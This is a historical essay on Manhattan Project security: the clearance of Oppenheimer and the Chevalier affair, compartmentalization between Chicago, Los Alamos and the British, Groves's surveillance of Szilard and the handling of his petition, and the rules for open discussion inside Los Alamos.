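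### Clearing Oppenheimer

Pash's inquiry soon led him to Oppenheimer, who knew several of the Berkeley suspects. Oppenheimer had worked on the project since late 1941, and Groves made him head of Los Alamos in February 1943, although he had only an interim clearance from the OSRD. Bush and Conant knew in general about his past. In the 1930s he had joined front organizations and regularly given money to causes that the Communists supported. The National Counterintelligence Center says that his wife Kitty, his brother Frank and Frank's wife had all been party members, but that he never was. Nelson had been the best friend of Kitty's earlier husband, a Communist who died in the Spanish Civil War. The Nazi-Soviet pact of 1939 gave Oppenheimer serious doubts about the Communists, but he kept sending money to Spanish relief through the party until the spring of 1942.

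Lansdale wrote that he would ordinarily have refused clearance on such a record alone. He remembered Groves searching hard for another director and finding nobody suitable. Lansdale once asked Groves what he would do if they became convinced that Oppenheimer was a spy, and Groves answered that he would "blow the project wide open."

On 29 June 1943 Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." He set out three courses of action:

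- Groves could replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible.
- Groves could train a deputy at Los Alamos who might take over from him.
- Groves and General Strong could summon him to Washington, explain the Espionage Act, and tell him that the government knew of his Communist affiliations and would tolerate no leaks.

Pash recommended the meeting in Washington. He expected Oppenheimer to cooperate to protect his reputation and the honor that success would bring him. He also proposed assigning Oppenheimer two bodyguards, who would report on him while he believed they were there to protect him from Axis agents. Lansdale later recalled that Pash had argued very strongly against clearance, but Pash's June proposal was close to Bush's idea of keeping a doubtful scientist on the project and watching him.

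In a memorandum of 6 July, Lansdale prepared Groves for a frank talk with Oppenheimer. Groves was to say that the American Communist Party was trying to get information about the project for the Soviet Union, and that party members and people who followed its line would have to leave. There would be no mass dismissals, and no one would lose his job without very substantial evidence of involvement in party activities. This standard of proof was fairly high, but it applied to a person's politics, and investigators did not have to show that he had leaked anything.

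The memorandum also listed five "Communist front" organizations with which Oppenheimer had been associated. They included the American Civil Liberties Union and Consumers Union, which tests household products. Lansdale's list shows how easily such memberships got into a file, and he complained in his memoir about officers who read too much into them. He suggested asking Oppenheimer which Communists he knew, to see whether he would try to conceal any. Lansdale had already listed some of Oppenheimer's friends, including Haakon Chevalier, a professor of French at Berkeley.

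Groves visited Los Alamos and on 15 July gave verbal orders to clear Oppenheimer. He confirmed them in writing on 20 July, telling the district engineer to issue the clearance "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer." He explained that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project." Four years later he told the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have made this decision. Groves was responsible for both security and finishing the bomb on time, while an officer in such an agency would be blamed for a spy but not for a delay.

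He also believed that Oppenheimer was fundamentally loyal. Lansdale had reached the same view after questioning Oppenheimer and talking at length with Kitty, who he thought was determined not to let herself or her husband put the job at risk. People under investigation have reason to make a good impression, so the recording from Nelson's house is better evidence. Nelson and Weinberg, who did not know anyone was listening, complained that Oppenheimer had drifted away from his old friends. "You won't hardly believe the change that has taken place," Weinberg said. Nelson blamed Kitty's influence. They also agreed that Oppenheimer had never joined the party.

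### The Chevalier affair

About five weeks after the clearance, Oppenheimer gave the security officers a much better reason to distrust him. *Oppenheimer, Unredacted* (Wellerstein, 2015) recounts the version of events he eventually gave. At a party in late 1942 or early 1943, Chevalier sounded him out about passing secrets to the Soviet Union, on behalf of another scientist, George Eltenton. Oppenheimer recalled telling Chevalier plainly that this was a bad idea. He did not tell the security officers about the conversation for months.

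In late August 1943, on a visit to Berkeley, Oppenheimer met Pash and told him that Eltenton was a risk. He would not name the friend who had acted as go-between. In this account, the matter went beyond a remark at a party, and the friend had been an intermediary between employees of the Radiation Laboratory and Soviet representatives. Oppenheimer said he saw no need to identify the friend because he was certain that the friend had stopped. He seems to have hoped that the officers would deal with Eltenton and leave his friend Chevalier alone. This was naive, because if Pash believed there was a group of informants at the laboratory, the go-between was the person who could lead him to them.

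Groves finally ordered Oppenheimer to give the name, and he did. Security officers questioned him again over the next several years and got contradictory answers. Wellerstein thinks Oppenheimer was trying to shield his friends. Chevalier still lost his university post, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, which considers it unlikely that he ever passed on any secrets.

This episode is a stronger argument against Oppenheimer than his donations or his relatives, because it concerns his conduct while he was running Los Alamos. He had waited months to report an approach on behalf of a foreign power and then misled the officer investigating it. Groves still kept him on. Lansdale's agents watched him for the rest of the war, and Lansdale believed they covered all of his activities. Lansdale wrote that they never had reason to regret the clearance.

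### The hearing of 1954

After the war Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb program, and in 1949 he opposed a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb. In late 1953 William Borden, until recently chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Hoover that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Lansdale found nothing new in the charges except the opposition to the hydrogen bomb; he and Groves had known the rest in 1943. The commission held a hearing in April and May 1954, though it could have let Oppenheimer's consulting contract expire, since it had less than three months to run. The commission's lawyer drew his questions for witnesses from the wartime files, which Oppenheimer's lawyers were not allowed to see.

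Groves testified that he would be amazed if Oppenheimer ever knowingly committed a disloyal act, but also that he would not clear Oppenheimer now. These statements are consistent if the test for clearance had changed. In 1943 Groves could weigh Oppenheimer's value against the risk, but as he read the later Atomic Energy Act, the commission had to refuse anyone whose associations might make him a danger, however useful the person was. Lansdale called the statements wholly inconsistent and suspected that someone had put pressure on Groves.

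The Chevalier affair harmed Oppenheimer most. He admitted that he had lied to the security officers, and when asked why, he replied, "Because I was an idiot." The board ruled against him two to one, and the commission upheld the decision, also by a divided vote.

In December 2022, the Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, vacated the commission's 1954 decision on Oppenheimer's clearance. *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) states that the commission followed a flawed process that violated its own regulations. The flawed process does not change what Oppenheimer told Pash. Wellerstein read the passages censored from the published hearing transcript and found that they hardly touched on Chevalier. In his view, they make Oppenheimer look neither more nor less of a security risk.

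### Loyal people kept out, spies let in

A clearance system can fail by excluding loyal people or by admitting spies. Mistaken exclusions are hard to count, because nobody finds out what a rejected scientist would have done. The project nearly lost the directors of both the Met Lab and Los Alamos this way. Compton and Oppenheimer got in because Bush and Groves knew how valuable they were and could overrule the objections. A graduate student who had signed the same petitions or had the same friends had no such protector, so most of the people mistakenly excluded were probably ones Groves never heard of.

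Security screening also failed to keep spies out of Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British mission, Theodore Hall, a young physicist from Harvard, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, all worked there and gave its secrets to the Soviet Union. The project's security agents knew nothing about the espionage there until late in the summer of 1945. Groves told the 1954 hearing that the British had "deliberately lied" about Fuchs, but Wellerstein notes that he tended to rail against the British when anyone brought up the secrets lost under his command.

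The best argument for the vetting is that Soviet officials did recruit through the American Communist Party. Weinberg offered his help because he believed in the party's cause. An officer in 1943 could reasonably refuse secrets to party members without thinking that every member was a spy. The removals also appear to have had some effect, since the National Counterintelligence Center knows of no further Soviet attempts to get information from the Berkeley laboratory after the dismissal there in 1944. Clearing Oppenheimer was the largest risk, and it gave Groves the director he wanted.

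But background checks were only partly responsible for identifying security risks. Pash's microphones caught Weinberg when he was already on the project, and the FBI's pursuit of a Soviet agent exposed Hiskey after he had left Chicago with his papers. The checks relied on visible signs such as petitions, donations and radical friends. Oppenheimer had many of these, so the security force spent years watching him, while the spies at Los Alamos attracted much less attention.

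The charge that the system punished people for their politics is strongest where officials relied on signs such as a place in a photograph or membership in the American Civil Liberties Union. The recording of Weinberg and the papers in Hiskey's baggage, by contrast, were evidence of conduct. The Army used dismissal and the draft in both strong and weak cases, so nobody outside the security force could tell them apart.

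Lansdale came to think that the law also focused on the wrong problem. Most security problems, he wrote, arose from carelessness and from strong personalities who would not take direction, and heavy penalties for espionage did little about either. When his office drafted a bill on atomic energy in 1945, he wanted security rules written like traffic laws, with mild penalties for careless conduct, regardless of the person's politics, and no need to prove intent. The Justice Department wanted harsher provisions, and his version never reached Congress.

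## The Chicago laboratory's conflict with Groves

Scientists at the Met Lab particularly resented the barriers between sites because they had once seen nearly the whole problem. In 1942 Compton's laboratory worked on reactors, plutonium chemistry and the theory of the bomb, with Oppenheimer leading the bomb group from that summer. Within a year DuPont had taken over the plutonium plant and Los Alamos the bomb. Unlike most operators at Y-12, a physicist in Chicago knew what to ask and often knew the person who could answer, but the rules kept the two from talking.

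### Engineers take over the reactors

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933 and helped Einstein draft the 1939 warning to Roosevelt. In January 1942 Compton telegraphed him at Columbia to ask for help organizing the new laboratory and later put him in charge of its technological division.

On 3 September Szilard (1942) sent Compton several memoranda, including one on secrecy and one on the shortage of uranium metal. The laboratory's electrical equipment could produce at most 125 pounds a day. On a hunch, Szilard had asked a beryllium company to try its own process on uranium. He admitted that this slightly exceeded his authority, because metal production fell between his division and the chemists'. For such jobs he wanted small "task forces" that cut across the divisions, each led by someone "familiar with all the aspects of the question." The District's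 regulations instead confined each team to its own phase of the work.

Compton had a different plan for the reactors. On 22 October he told Szilard that engineers would be responsible for designing the production units. A physicist would sponsor each type of reactor, supplying ideas and calculations, and a committee under Fermi would review the plans. Compton had looked for an experienced engineering group at Standard Oil, DuPont, Westinghouse and General Electric, but none was free.

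DuPont agreed later, after insisting on a review of the whole program. Compton's deputy, Norman Hilberry, recalled in *Norman Hilberry's Interview* (1965) that a DuPont executive gave the plutonium process no more than one chance in a hundred, which infuriated Compton. The physicist Eugene Wigner strongly opposed bringing in industrial firms. He was convinced that a single bomb would be devastating enough, and that scientists could build the facilities for one or two bombs faster than industry could. Hilberry thought Wigner was probably right if the government wanted only one or two.

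According to the *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, the government wanted the plant to make about a pound of plutonium a day, roughly 250,000 times the total that existed by September 1943 (about four-millionths of a pound). That scale was a good reason to give the plant to an industrial company, but the physicists who had worked out the process lost much of their say in how to use it as a result.

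### What Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other

In December 1942, Compton asked the OSRD's uranium committee for more people to be free of compartmentalization, though he did not want to abolish it. He was concerned that scientists were exchanging too little data and that this was delaying solutions to problems with the bomb. Instead, he got a written agreement on what information his laboratory and Oppenheimer's could exchange, which the two men settled with Groves in June 1943. The National Counterintelligence Center describes its terms.

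Information could pass between the laboratories only if it would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos." This was stricter than the ordinary need-to-know rule, which required only one person's need. Information about the purity of plutonium, for example, would presumably have qualified, because the Chicago chemists had to achieve that purity and the bomb designers had to work with it. A Chicago physicist who wanted to know how the bomb worked in order to judge which problems were urgent would have had a much weaker case. Read literally, the test also ruled out sharing a Chicago result that was useful only to Los Alamos, though the negotiators probably did not intend that.

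The agreement named the people at each laboratory who could exchange information through formal reports, secret correspondence, or visits and conferences. For the most sensitive matters, and whenever there was serious doubt, they could exchange information only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader from Los Alamos visited Chicago. No Chicago scientist saw the bomb laboratory in return for these visits.

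Chicago and Los Alamos could not discuss production reactors, military weapons, or the time schedules of the various developments. The first restriction mostly kept Chicago's knowledge from Los Alamos, and the second mostly kept Los Alamos's knowledge from Chicago. Without the schedules, neither laboratory could easily tell whether a delay in its own work would hold up the other's.

The negotiators said their main aim was "as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible." The agreement did make exchange somewhat easier, because a scientist with a named contact and a list of approved subjects could write a letter without first asking Groves for permission. But even Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the rules were "not quite as liberal as may later prove warranted." In the weeks after they took effect, Oppenheimer and the physicist Edward Teller, who was working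 part-time at Los Alamos, thought the laboratory's links with other sites were inadequate. Their complaint is harder to dismiss than Chicago's, because the agreement favored Los Alamos and Oppenheimer had helped negotiate it.

### The British

British officials and scientists who came to the United States in late 1942 also faced compartmentalization. Many thought it had already made efficient work impossible, and they were surprised to learn that Groves planned more of it. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they soon found that the Americans used it as "a convenient excuse for withholding information."

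Conant's letter to Bush of 14 December 1942, described in Wellerstein (2012), *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, largely supports them. Conant thought the only reason to share military secrets with an ally was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing bomb material, he argued, so American knowledge of how to produce it would not help the British fight Germany. He wanted to leave them out of reactors, plutonium and bomb design, which he expected would make secrecy easier to control. He accepted that Canada might respond by withholding heavy water or, more seriously, uranium ore.

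Conant and Bush also suspected that the British were thinking about postwar scientific and commercial prestige, although Conant did not mention this in the letter. Secrecy was a real concern, but they also had other reasons to want the policy it supported.

The day after Conant's letter, Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked on behalf of the Military Policy Committee for clear instructions on exchange with the British. At one point he thought he had persuaded Roosevelt to restrict the exchange. But by mid-1943 Churchill had won Roosevelt over, and the two signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August.

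The agreement promised "full and effective interchange" in scientific research, but only between people "engaged in the same sections of the field." For the design, construction and operation of large plants, it left exchange to "ad hoc arrangements" that would help finish the project as early as possible. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, quotes these clauses in a comment beneath Wellerstein's article and points out that they were just what Groves needed. A British engineer who asked about Hanford had to show that the answer would speed up the bomb, and Groves controlled the arrangements. Arneson notes in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that the British also agreed that the two countries would settle any postwar commercial advantages separately.

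Groves kept the British almost completely out of Hanford, which the physicist James Chadwick visited once. He also gave the Canadian laboratories at Montreal and Chalk River very little American information. But British scientists joined Los Alamos, where they learned a good deal about plutonium and made major contributions to the bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was spying for the Soviet Union. Conant had correctly warned that a larger partnership would make secrets harder to keep, though he was wrong to think the British had little to offer. The restrictions that remained after the Quebec Agreement protected industrial methods, which Britain would want after the war, much better than they protected the design of the weapon.

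### Szilard and Groves

Szilard was an early advocate of secrecy. In 1939 he urged American and French physicists to withhold their results on fission, while Fermi wanted to publish. He quarreled with the Army over secrecy between people already on the project. In a memorandum to Compton about his patents, he complained that he still had no definite clearance and could not discuss his own idea for a bomb, the "autocatalytic explosion," with Wigner and Teller, two of his oldest friends. He thought the war would probably end before the project was ready, and he blamed scattered responsibility and the official attitude toward creative scientists. After the war he claimed that compartmentalization had delayed the project by eighteen months.

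On Monday, 26 October 1942, Compton asked Szilard to leave the laboratory within 48 hours. Szilard recorded the conversation that week in *Aide Memoir* (1942). Compton told him that his presence made it very difficult to get the physicists and engineers to work together, and offered him a salary and a loose connection with Chicago while based at Columbia. Szilard replied that the money would amount to a pension. On Wednesday Compton suggested a separate group at another Chicago institute, where Szilard could develop a reactor cooled by liquid bismuth. Szilard called this "exile" and refused, saying that he would still attend the committee meetings where the arguments took place, so any friction would continue.

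That Wednesday, Groves's office drafted a letter to the Attorney General for the Secretary of War to sign. The draft, reproduced in *The plot against Leo Szilard* (Wellerstein, 2015), described Szilard as an "enemy alien," said that the government would have to dispense with his services without delay, and asked for his internment "for the duration of the war." It did not accuse him of doing anything. Wellerstein explains that Compton had feared Szilard might leave the project, and Groves did not want a disgruntled man with so much knowledge at large.

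Groves never sent the letter. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Compton stopped him with a hasty telegram. Compton, who had set off the crisis by trying to move Szilard out, then came to terms with him. As far as Wellerstein knows, Groves did not intern any scientist during the war, though he considered interning at least one other, the French physicist Hans Halban.

Instead, Groves had Szilard watched. Agents followed him on trips, including one to Washington in June 1943. Gene Dannen, who has collected many of the documents on Szilard, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that agents also searched his rooms without warrants and monitored his mail and telephone calls. They found very little. Security officials recommended ending the surveillance that June, but Groves ordered them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results." He wrote that a single letter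 or telephone call every three months would be enough to pass vital information.

A careful spy might have communicated that rarely, but the same argument would justify watching anyone forever, since no number of uneventful reports could disprove it. Groves wanted the investigation to continue until he knew "for certain" that Szilard was completely reliable. Szilard did not help his case. Hilberry remembered him losing the agents in railroad stations, and Byers (2002) recalls in *Fermi and Szilard* Szilard's stories of slipping away from them, then greeting them and inviting them for coffee on a cold day.

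In a memorandum of June 1945, Groves called Szilard "untrustworthy and uncooperative" and said he had kept him on at a large salary "solely for security reasons." This resembles Bush's reasoning when he cleared Compton, and Wellerstein interprets it that way. Dannen argues instead that Groves was determined to get Szilard's patent rights and made him choose between giving them up and leaving. Szilard went without his salary for part of early 1943 while he and Groves argued about the patents, so Groves's explanation was at least oversimplified.

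Groves had grounds for concern even without evidence of spying. Szilard knew a great deal, respected no chain of command, and told many people that he feared the American military would set up a dictatorship. Hilberry found him friendly and brilliant but thought it conceivable that he would try to bring about a world government on his own. "You did not assign Leo anything," Hilberry said. The laboratory used Szilard as a "communication device," picking up ideas in one group and carrying them to the next. This made him valuable to a research laboratory but nearly impossible to fit into a need-to-know system.

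### Who could argue about the bomb

Despite the security restrictions, scientists at the Met Lab held seminars on what atomic energy would mean for society. In January 1944 Szilard urged Bush to speed up the work, because he thought that unless the bomb was used in the war, the public would not understand its power or accept the sacrifices needed for peace. By the spring of 1945 he was instead trying to warn Roosevelt about the dangers of using it, but Roosevelt died before they could meet. Szilard then took his memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who refused to pass it on to President Truman.

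In a report dated 11 June, a Met Lab committee under the physicist James Franck proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on atomic policy, had already unanimously recommended using the bomb against Japan without warning. Byers concludes from the report's wording that Franck's committee did not know how far planning for the bomb's use had advanced.

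Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Stimson with a letter disagreeing with it. He then sat with Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi on the panel that gave a second opinion. They saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." All four knew more about the project than Franck's group, which may have made their advice better informed, but it also meant that the advice that counted came from the scientists with the most access.

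The Army classified the Franck Report "Secret" and released it with changes in 1946. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares that version with the original. Some of the changes had a plausible security purpose. For instance, the censors removed references to thorium when Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's supply. But they also made changes with no such purpose, cutting a sentence that warned that early, unannounced use of the bomb might lead other countries "to regard us as a nascent Germany" (one word is hard to make out under the deletions) and altering a line that said the decision should not be left "to military tacticians alone."

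Szilard next tried petitioning Truman. The first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), asked him not to use atomic bombs at all in the present phase of the war. It received 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard rewrote it to win wider support. The final version of 17 July, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in detail. Seventy people signed it, including Szilard.

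Szilard's covering letter to colleagues on 4 July was marked "Secret." In it he explained that the petition rested on purely moral considerations, because arguments about expediency would require a thorough analysis of the postwar situation. People restricted by compartmentalization could also make a moral appeal without knowing the Army's plans.

To sign the petition, a person had to know that the bomb existed. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, in *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), notes that this ruled out much of the workforce. What happened varied by site:

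- In Chicago the signers included Wigner and an assistant director, but also junior chemists, research assistants, a technician and several biologists. Knowledge of the bomb had evidently spread well beyond the reactor designers, which fits Szilard's remark that "significant matters gradually leak through anyway."
- At Oak Ridge, Wigner brought a copy that quickly found willing signers. Military authorities stopped it on the grounds that it implied the project had a usable weapon.
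- At Los Alamos the scientists knew about the weapon, but most never heard of the petition. Teller had meant to collect signatures there until Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure.

The objection at Oak Ridge was correct in that the petition revealed the secret to anyone who did not know it. But the same reasoning would have ruled out circulating any petition about the bomb. Even the poll that Compton requested in Chicago that July needed special handling. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, describes delivering the questions in person to eight section chiefs, who showed them to people individually. Daniels then collected and destroyed every copy.

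Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as "Secret," and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. It is still in the War Department's files on the bomb, in the same folder as a copy of the Franck Report. The Atomic Energy Commission did not declassify Szilard's own copy until July 1957. Truman might well have ignored the petition, given the advice he already had, but the official route let people who opposed it make that decision for him.

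Groves was looking for evidence against Szilard while Szilard collected signatures. On 4 July, the date of Szilard's covering letter, Groves asked Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, what Szilard had told him when they met in Washington in 1943. Dannen believes Groves was looking for a violation of the Espionage Act (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, 1995). Cherwell replied that Szilard had complained about excessive compartmentalization but that "his security was good to the point of brusqueness." Szilard had even refused to discuss a point from their work together at Oxford because he was now employed by the American government.

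Someone in the project later drew up lists that marked the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date each had left. In his notes to the petition, Dannen interprets the lists as a sign of retaliation. Few of the signers continued in weapons work. Many could not get clearance, according to the museum, while others objected to the work on moral grounds.

Groves kept trying to limit discussion after Japan surrendered. On 15 September 1945 he wrote to the University of Chicago's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, about a conference on the consequences of the new weapons. In the letter, preserved in the papers of Szilard (1945), he limited discussion to the government's published account of the project. He warned that even wrong guesses would be damaging if they came from such a group. At a conference in Chicago that month, Franck conceded that the Army had needed to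 enforce secrecy relentlessly, though he thought this had done great harm.

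## Open discussion inside Los Alamos

Los Alamos was the main exception to compartmentalization. Its scientists could discuss nearly the whole problem of the bomb with each other, and in return they accepted stricter isolation from everyone else, including old friends and most people at the project's other sites. Nobody could list in advance the problems that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would work on together, so nobody could specify what each of them would need to know. Groves would accept this much discussion only if something else protected the secrets. The site's location on a remote New Mexico mesa, separated from the nearest towns by a line of cliffs, provided part of that protection.

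### The plan to put scientists in uniform

Groves originally wanted a military laboratory staffed by scientists with Army commissions, and Oppenheimer agreed. The plan failed when Oppenheimer started recruiting, as Seidel recounts in *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost*. On 30 January 1943 Oppenheimer met four physicists at the Biltmore Hotel in New York. They included Isidor Rabi, deputy director of the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Robert Bacher, a Cornell physicist working at the same laboratory. Bacher asked who would have final authority over the new laboratory. "It took some time to get it out of him," he recalled, and the answer horrified them.

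Oppenheimer reported their objections to Conant. They argued that military control would cause friction and damage morale. More important, everyone would have to follow any order the laboratory's military superiors gave on a disputed question, and the laboratory would "lose its scientific autonomy." An officer who thought an order was technically foolish could not argue or resign as easily as a civilian could. Oppenheimer warned that without a change he would lose the MIT men and probably others who had already agreed to come. Nuclear physicists were scarce and other war laboratories wanted to keep them, so Groves had to take the threat seriously.

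Groves and Conant (1943) set out the compromise in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer*, dated 25 February 1943, although McClenahan's *Secret Letters* describes a copy dated 23 February. The letter divided the work into two periods. During the experimental studies, the laboratory would be "on a strictly civilian basis," under a contract with the University of California. Once the staff moved on to large and dangerous ordnance experiments, no earlier than 1 January 1944, the scientists and engineers would be commissioned officers. Nobody who had joined as a civilian would have to accept a commission.

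The letter also made Oppenheimer responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The Army's commanding officer reported to Groves and provided guards to maintain the precautions "deemed necessary by the Scientific Director." This kept local officers from controlling what scientists told each other, but it also meant that Oppenheimer would take the blame for a leak. At a planning meeting on 6 March, whose notes Los Alamos National Laboratory published in 1983, he warned that if the scientists failed at secrecy, they would be "clamped down on so completely that a lot of us will leave." He had already asked Groves to assign them an Army intelligence officer.

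When Bacher took the job, he also submitted a resignation that would take effect the day the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and came as a consultant. Groves never carried out the second stage, but many soldiers worked in the laboratory anyway. They made up about 5 percent of its staff in August 1943 and half two years later, according to Thorpe's sociological biography *Oppenheimer* (2006). Most belonged to the Special Engineer Detachment, which the Army had set up for technically trained enlisted men, and few of them had the freedom that Rabi and Bacher had fought for.

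### Serber's lectures and Condon's resignation

The first recruits came from groups that had known little of each other's work. On 11 March Oppenheimer invited Fermi to a long conference at the new site, explaining that information had been "so highly compartmentalized" that they would gain from a thorough discussion (Oppenheimer (1943), in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi*). To give everyone the same starting point, Robert Serber, a theorist who had worked on the bomb with Oppenheimer at Berkeley, lectured on what physicists already knew. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, typed up the notes as a 24-page report, *The Los Alamos Primer*.

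Serber began by telling his audience that they were there to make a practical bomb. He then covered the physics of fission, the damage to expect and the ways of setting off an explosion. *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer* (Reed, 2017) explains how Serber calculated the critical mass. The number of neutrons in a core changes with time as e^(αt/τ), where τ is the average time a neutron travels before it causes a fission, about ten billionths of a second, and α depends on the radius of the core. The reaction grows if α is positive and dies out if it is negative, so the radius at which α equals zero gives the critical mass. For a bare sphere of uranium-235, Serber got 200 kilograms, roughly four times too much, partly because he underestimated how many neutrons each fission releases. He also considered adding a tamper, a heavy metal shell that reflects escaping neutrons back into the core. With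 a tamper of ordinary uranium, his early figures were 15 kilograms for uranium-235 and 5 for plutonium, both close to the correct values.

New arrivals therefore learned almost at once how much material a bomb needed, which was one of the project's most valuable numbers. At the conference that followed, from 15 to 24 April, Oppenheimer told them how soon that material might arrive. He reported that Lawrence's group planned to install 500 separation tanks by January 1944, and that the project hoped to make 300 grams of plutonium a day by January 1945. Groves later forbade the laboratory's scientists to discuss production schedules like these at their general meetings.

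Condon resigned on 26 April. He told Oppenheimer that compartmentalization meant trying to do a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back," as Seidel reports in *Here's your damned organization chart*. Condon had run research at Westinghouse and knew how much a large laboratory depends on others. He objected mainly to the barriers around Los Alamos, which he thought would prevent effective contact with the sites whose work had to fit with the laboratory's. He had never firmly decided to stay, so the security policy may only have settled the matter. Oppenheimer never managed to replace him.

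### The memorandum of June 1943

Oppenheimer set out the internal rules on 21 June 1943 in a memorandum titled "Dissemination of Information." Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, reads it as a middle ground between the complete exchange that most scientists wanted and the strict division that Groves wanted. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* summarizes the policy:

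- Anyone could have access to written material if it would help him work more effectively or keep secrets more easily.
- A group leader could give someone access to particular pieces of information.
- A division leader could give general access to anyone with the proper clearance by writing a recommendation.
- The library kept a list of the people who could see all or some of the secret documents.
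- No rule governed speech, but everyone was supposed to think before talking.

This standard was looser than the District's need-to-know rule. The information only had to be helpful, and the person who decided was usually a scientist who understood the request. The provision about keeping secrets makes sense because a chemist who knows why a number is sensitive is less likely to mention it by accident. The lack of restrictions on conversation probably made the largest difference, since a physicist who could not get a report from the library could ask the man who had written it.

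### The colloquium

In early May 1943 Hans Bethe, who led the Theoretical Division, proposed regular meetings for the entire staff. The Governing Board, a committee of the laboratory's senior scientists and administrators, agreed to hold one every second Tuesday evening and put Teller in charge. This colloquium soon became weekly. Only staff members could attend, meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training.

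Speakers reported on the laboratory's own problems, and a regular listener would have had a fairly complete picture of the bomb and the progress toward it. The speakers often left out numbers, or practical details that would interest an enemy more than a physicist. Some talks covered subjects from outside the laboratory, such as a method of separating boron isotopes that Harold Urey was using at Columbia. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a talk on the theory of games.

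Oppenheimer reviewed the whole program at the first meeting. A few months later, Groves told him that this had "disturbed" both Groves and the post commander. The talk on boron also troubled Tolman. Their concern was reasonable, since one spy in the audience could learn what would have taken several spies to learn elsewhere. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, was one of the scientists who later had access.

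Oppenheimer answered that he was committed to the policy. He defended the colloquium as good for morale. Seidel writes that he also defended it as an aid to security, because people who understood the work would see why it had to stay secret. The evidence that it helped security is weak. Security patrols still picked up about thirty unlocked documents a week, many presumably left out by scientists who attended the talks.

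The argument that open discussion raised morale has better support. Bethe recalled that the meetings made everybody feel "a part of the whole." David Hawkins, who handled relations with the Army post, wrote that the colloquium did less to provide information than to maintain a "sense of common effort and responsibility." The physicist Victor Weisskopf similarly told an interviewer that people in the council of group leaders felt they knew what was really going on, but then corrected himself: "You hadn't, I actually think."

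Groves let the colloquium continue with two restrictions. It was open to scientific staff but not technicians, and nobody was to discuss engineering details from the Met Lab or Oak Ridge, or production schedules. These rules left much unclear, and the Governing Board argued about them at length on 28 October 1943. Thorpe, drawing on the minutes, reports that Teller opposed any limits. Teller said the colloquium existed to put a variety of problems before people who might have useful ideas, and that no one man could judge in advance which problems those would be. If there had to be restrictions, he wanted them to be specific. Oppenheimer replied that Los Alamos already had much more freedom than any other war laboratory and should avoid alarming the people who worried about it. He did not want to put the question to the group leaders.

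After Teller left for another meeting, the board decided that speakers could discuss all work done at Los Alamos, and any question from other sites' classified reports that had a "presumptive bearing" on that work. The board feared that Groves would stop sending the reports if its scientists talked too freely, so in his absence it did some of the restricting for him. The minutes also complicate many veterans' later story that Oppenheimer personally won open discussion from Groves. Oppenheimer did defend it to Groves, but Bethe had proposed the colloquium and Teller was its least compromising advocate.

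For technicians and most enlisted men, Los Alamos was compartmentalized much like the rest of the project. Jay Wechsler, a soldier assigned to Otto Frisch, the physicist who had named fission, repaired electronics and hunted for leaks in a vacuum system, but Frisch did not explain what the apparatus was for. Wechsler looked Frisch up in a directory of scientists in the report library, found the connection with fission, and worked out that he was probably handling an ionization chamber, which detects radiation. When he told Frisch that he thought he knew what they were doing, Frisch told him to get back to work. The soldiers in Richard Feynman's computing group also began without being told what their work was for. Other men picked up what they could from talk in the barracks.

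### The missing schedules

The restriction on sharing production schedules hurt Los Alamos most. The laboratory had to have a bomb ready by the time the plants had made enough material for one, so it needed to know when that would be. Under the agreement with Chicago, only three people at Los Alamos were supposed to receive estimates for large amounts of material. During the summer of 1943 the estimates were vague and contradicted each other, and the Governing Board complained that it could not plan the research sensibly.

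John Manley, an experimental physicist who had helped Oppenheimer plan the laboratory, explained the problem to Groves in a letter that Los Alamos National Laboratory reprinted. If a few specks of plutonium arrived, he could not divide them properly among the experiments without knowing how much more would come and when. The bomb designers also had to decide how much polonium to request, which depended on how much plutonium would be lost to get it. Manley wanted a liaison with Oak Ridge, and wrote that he could not understand Groves's feeling that such a person would be "in any sense competing with you."

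That remark suggests that Groves wanted more than secrecy. Thorpe argues that Groves did not want scientists to have a second set of estimates they could use to challenge his own, and that he used the schedules to press the laboratory to work faster. In November Groves's side finally agreed to let Oppenheimer visit the plants at Oak Ridge. Condon had been right about this problem, which eased in the spring of 1944, when material began to arrive.

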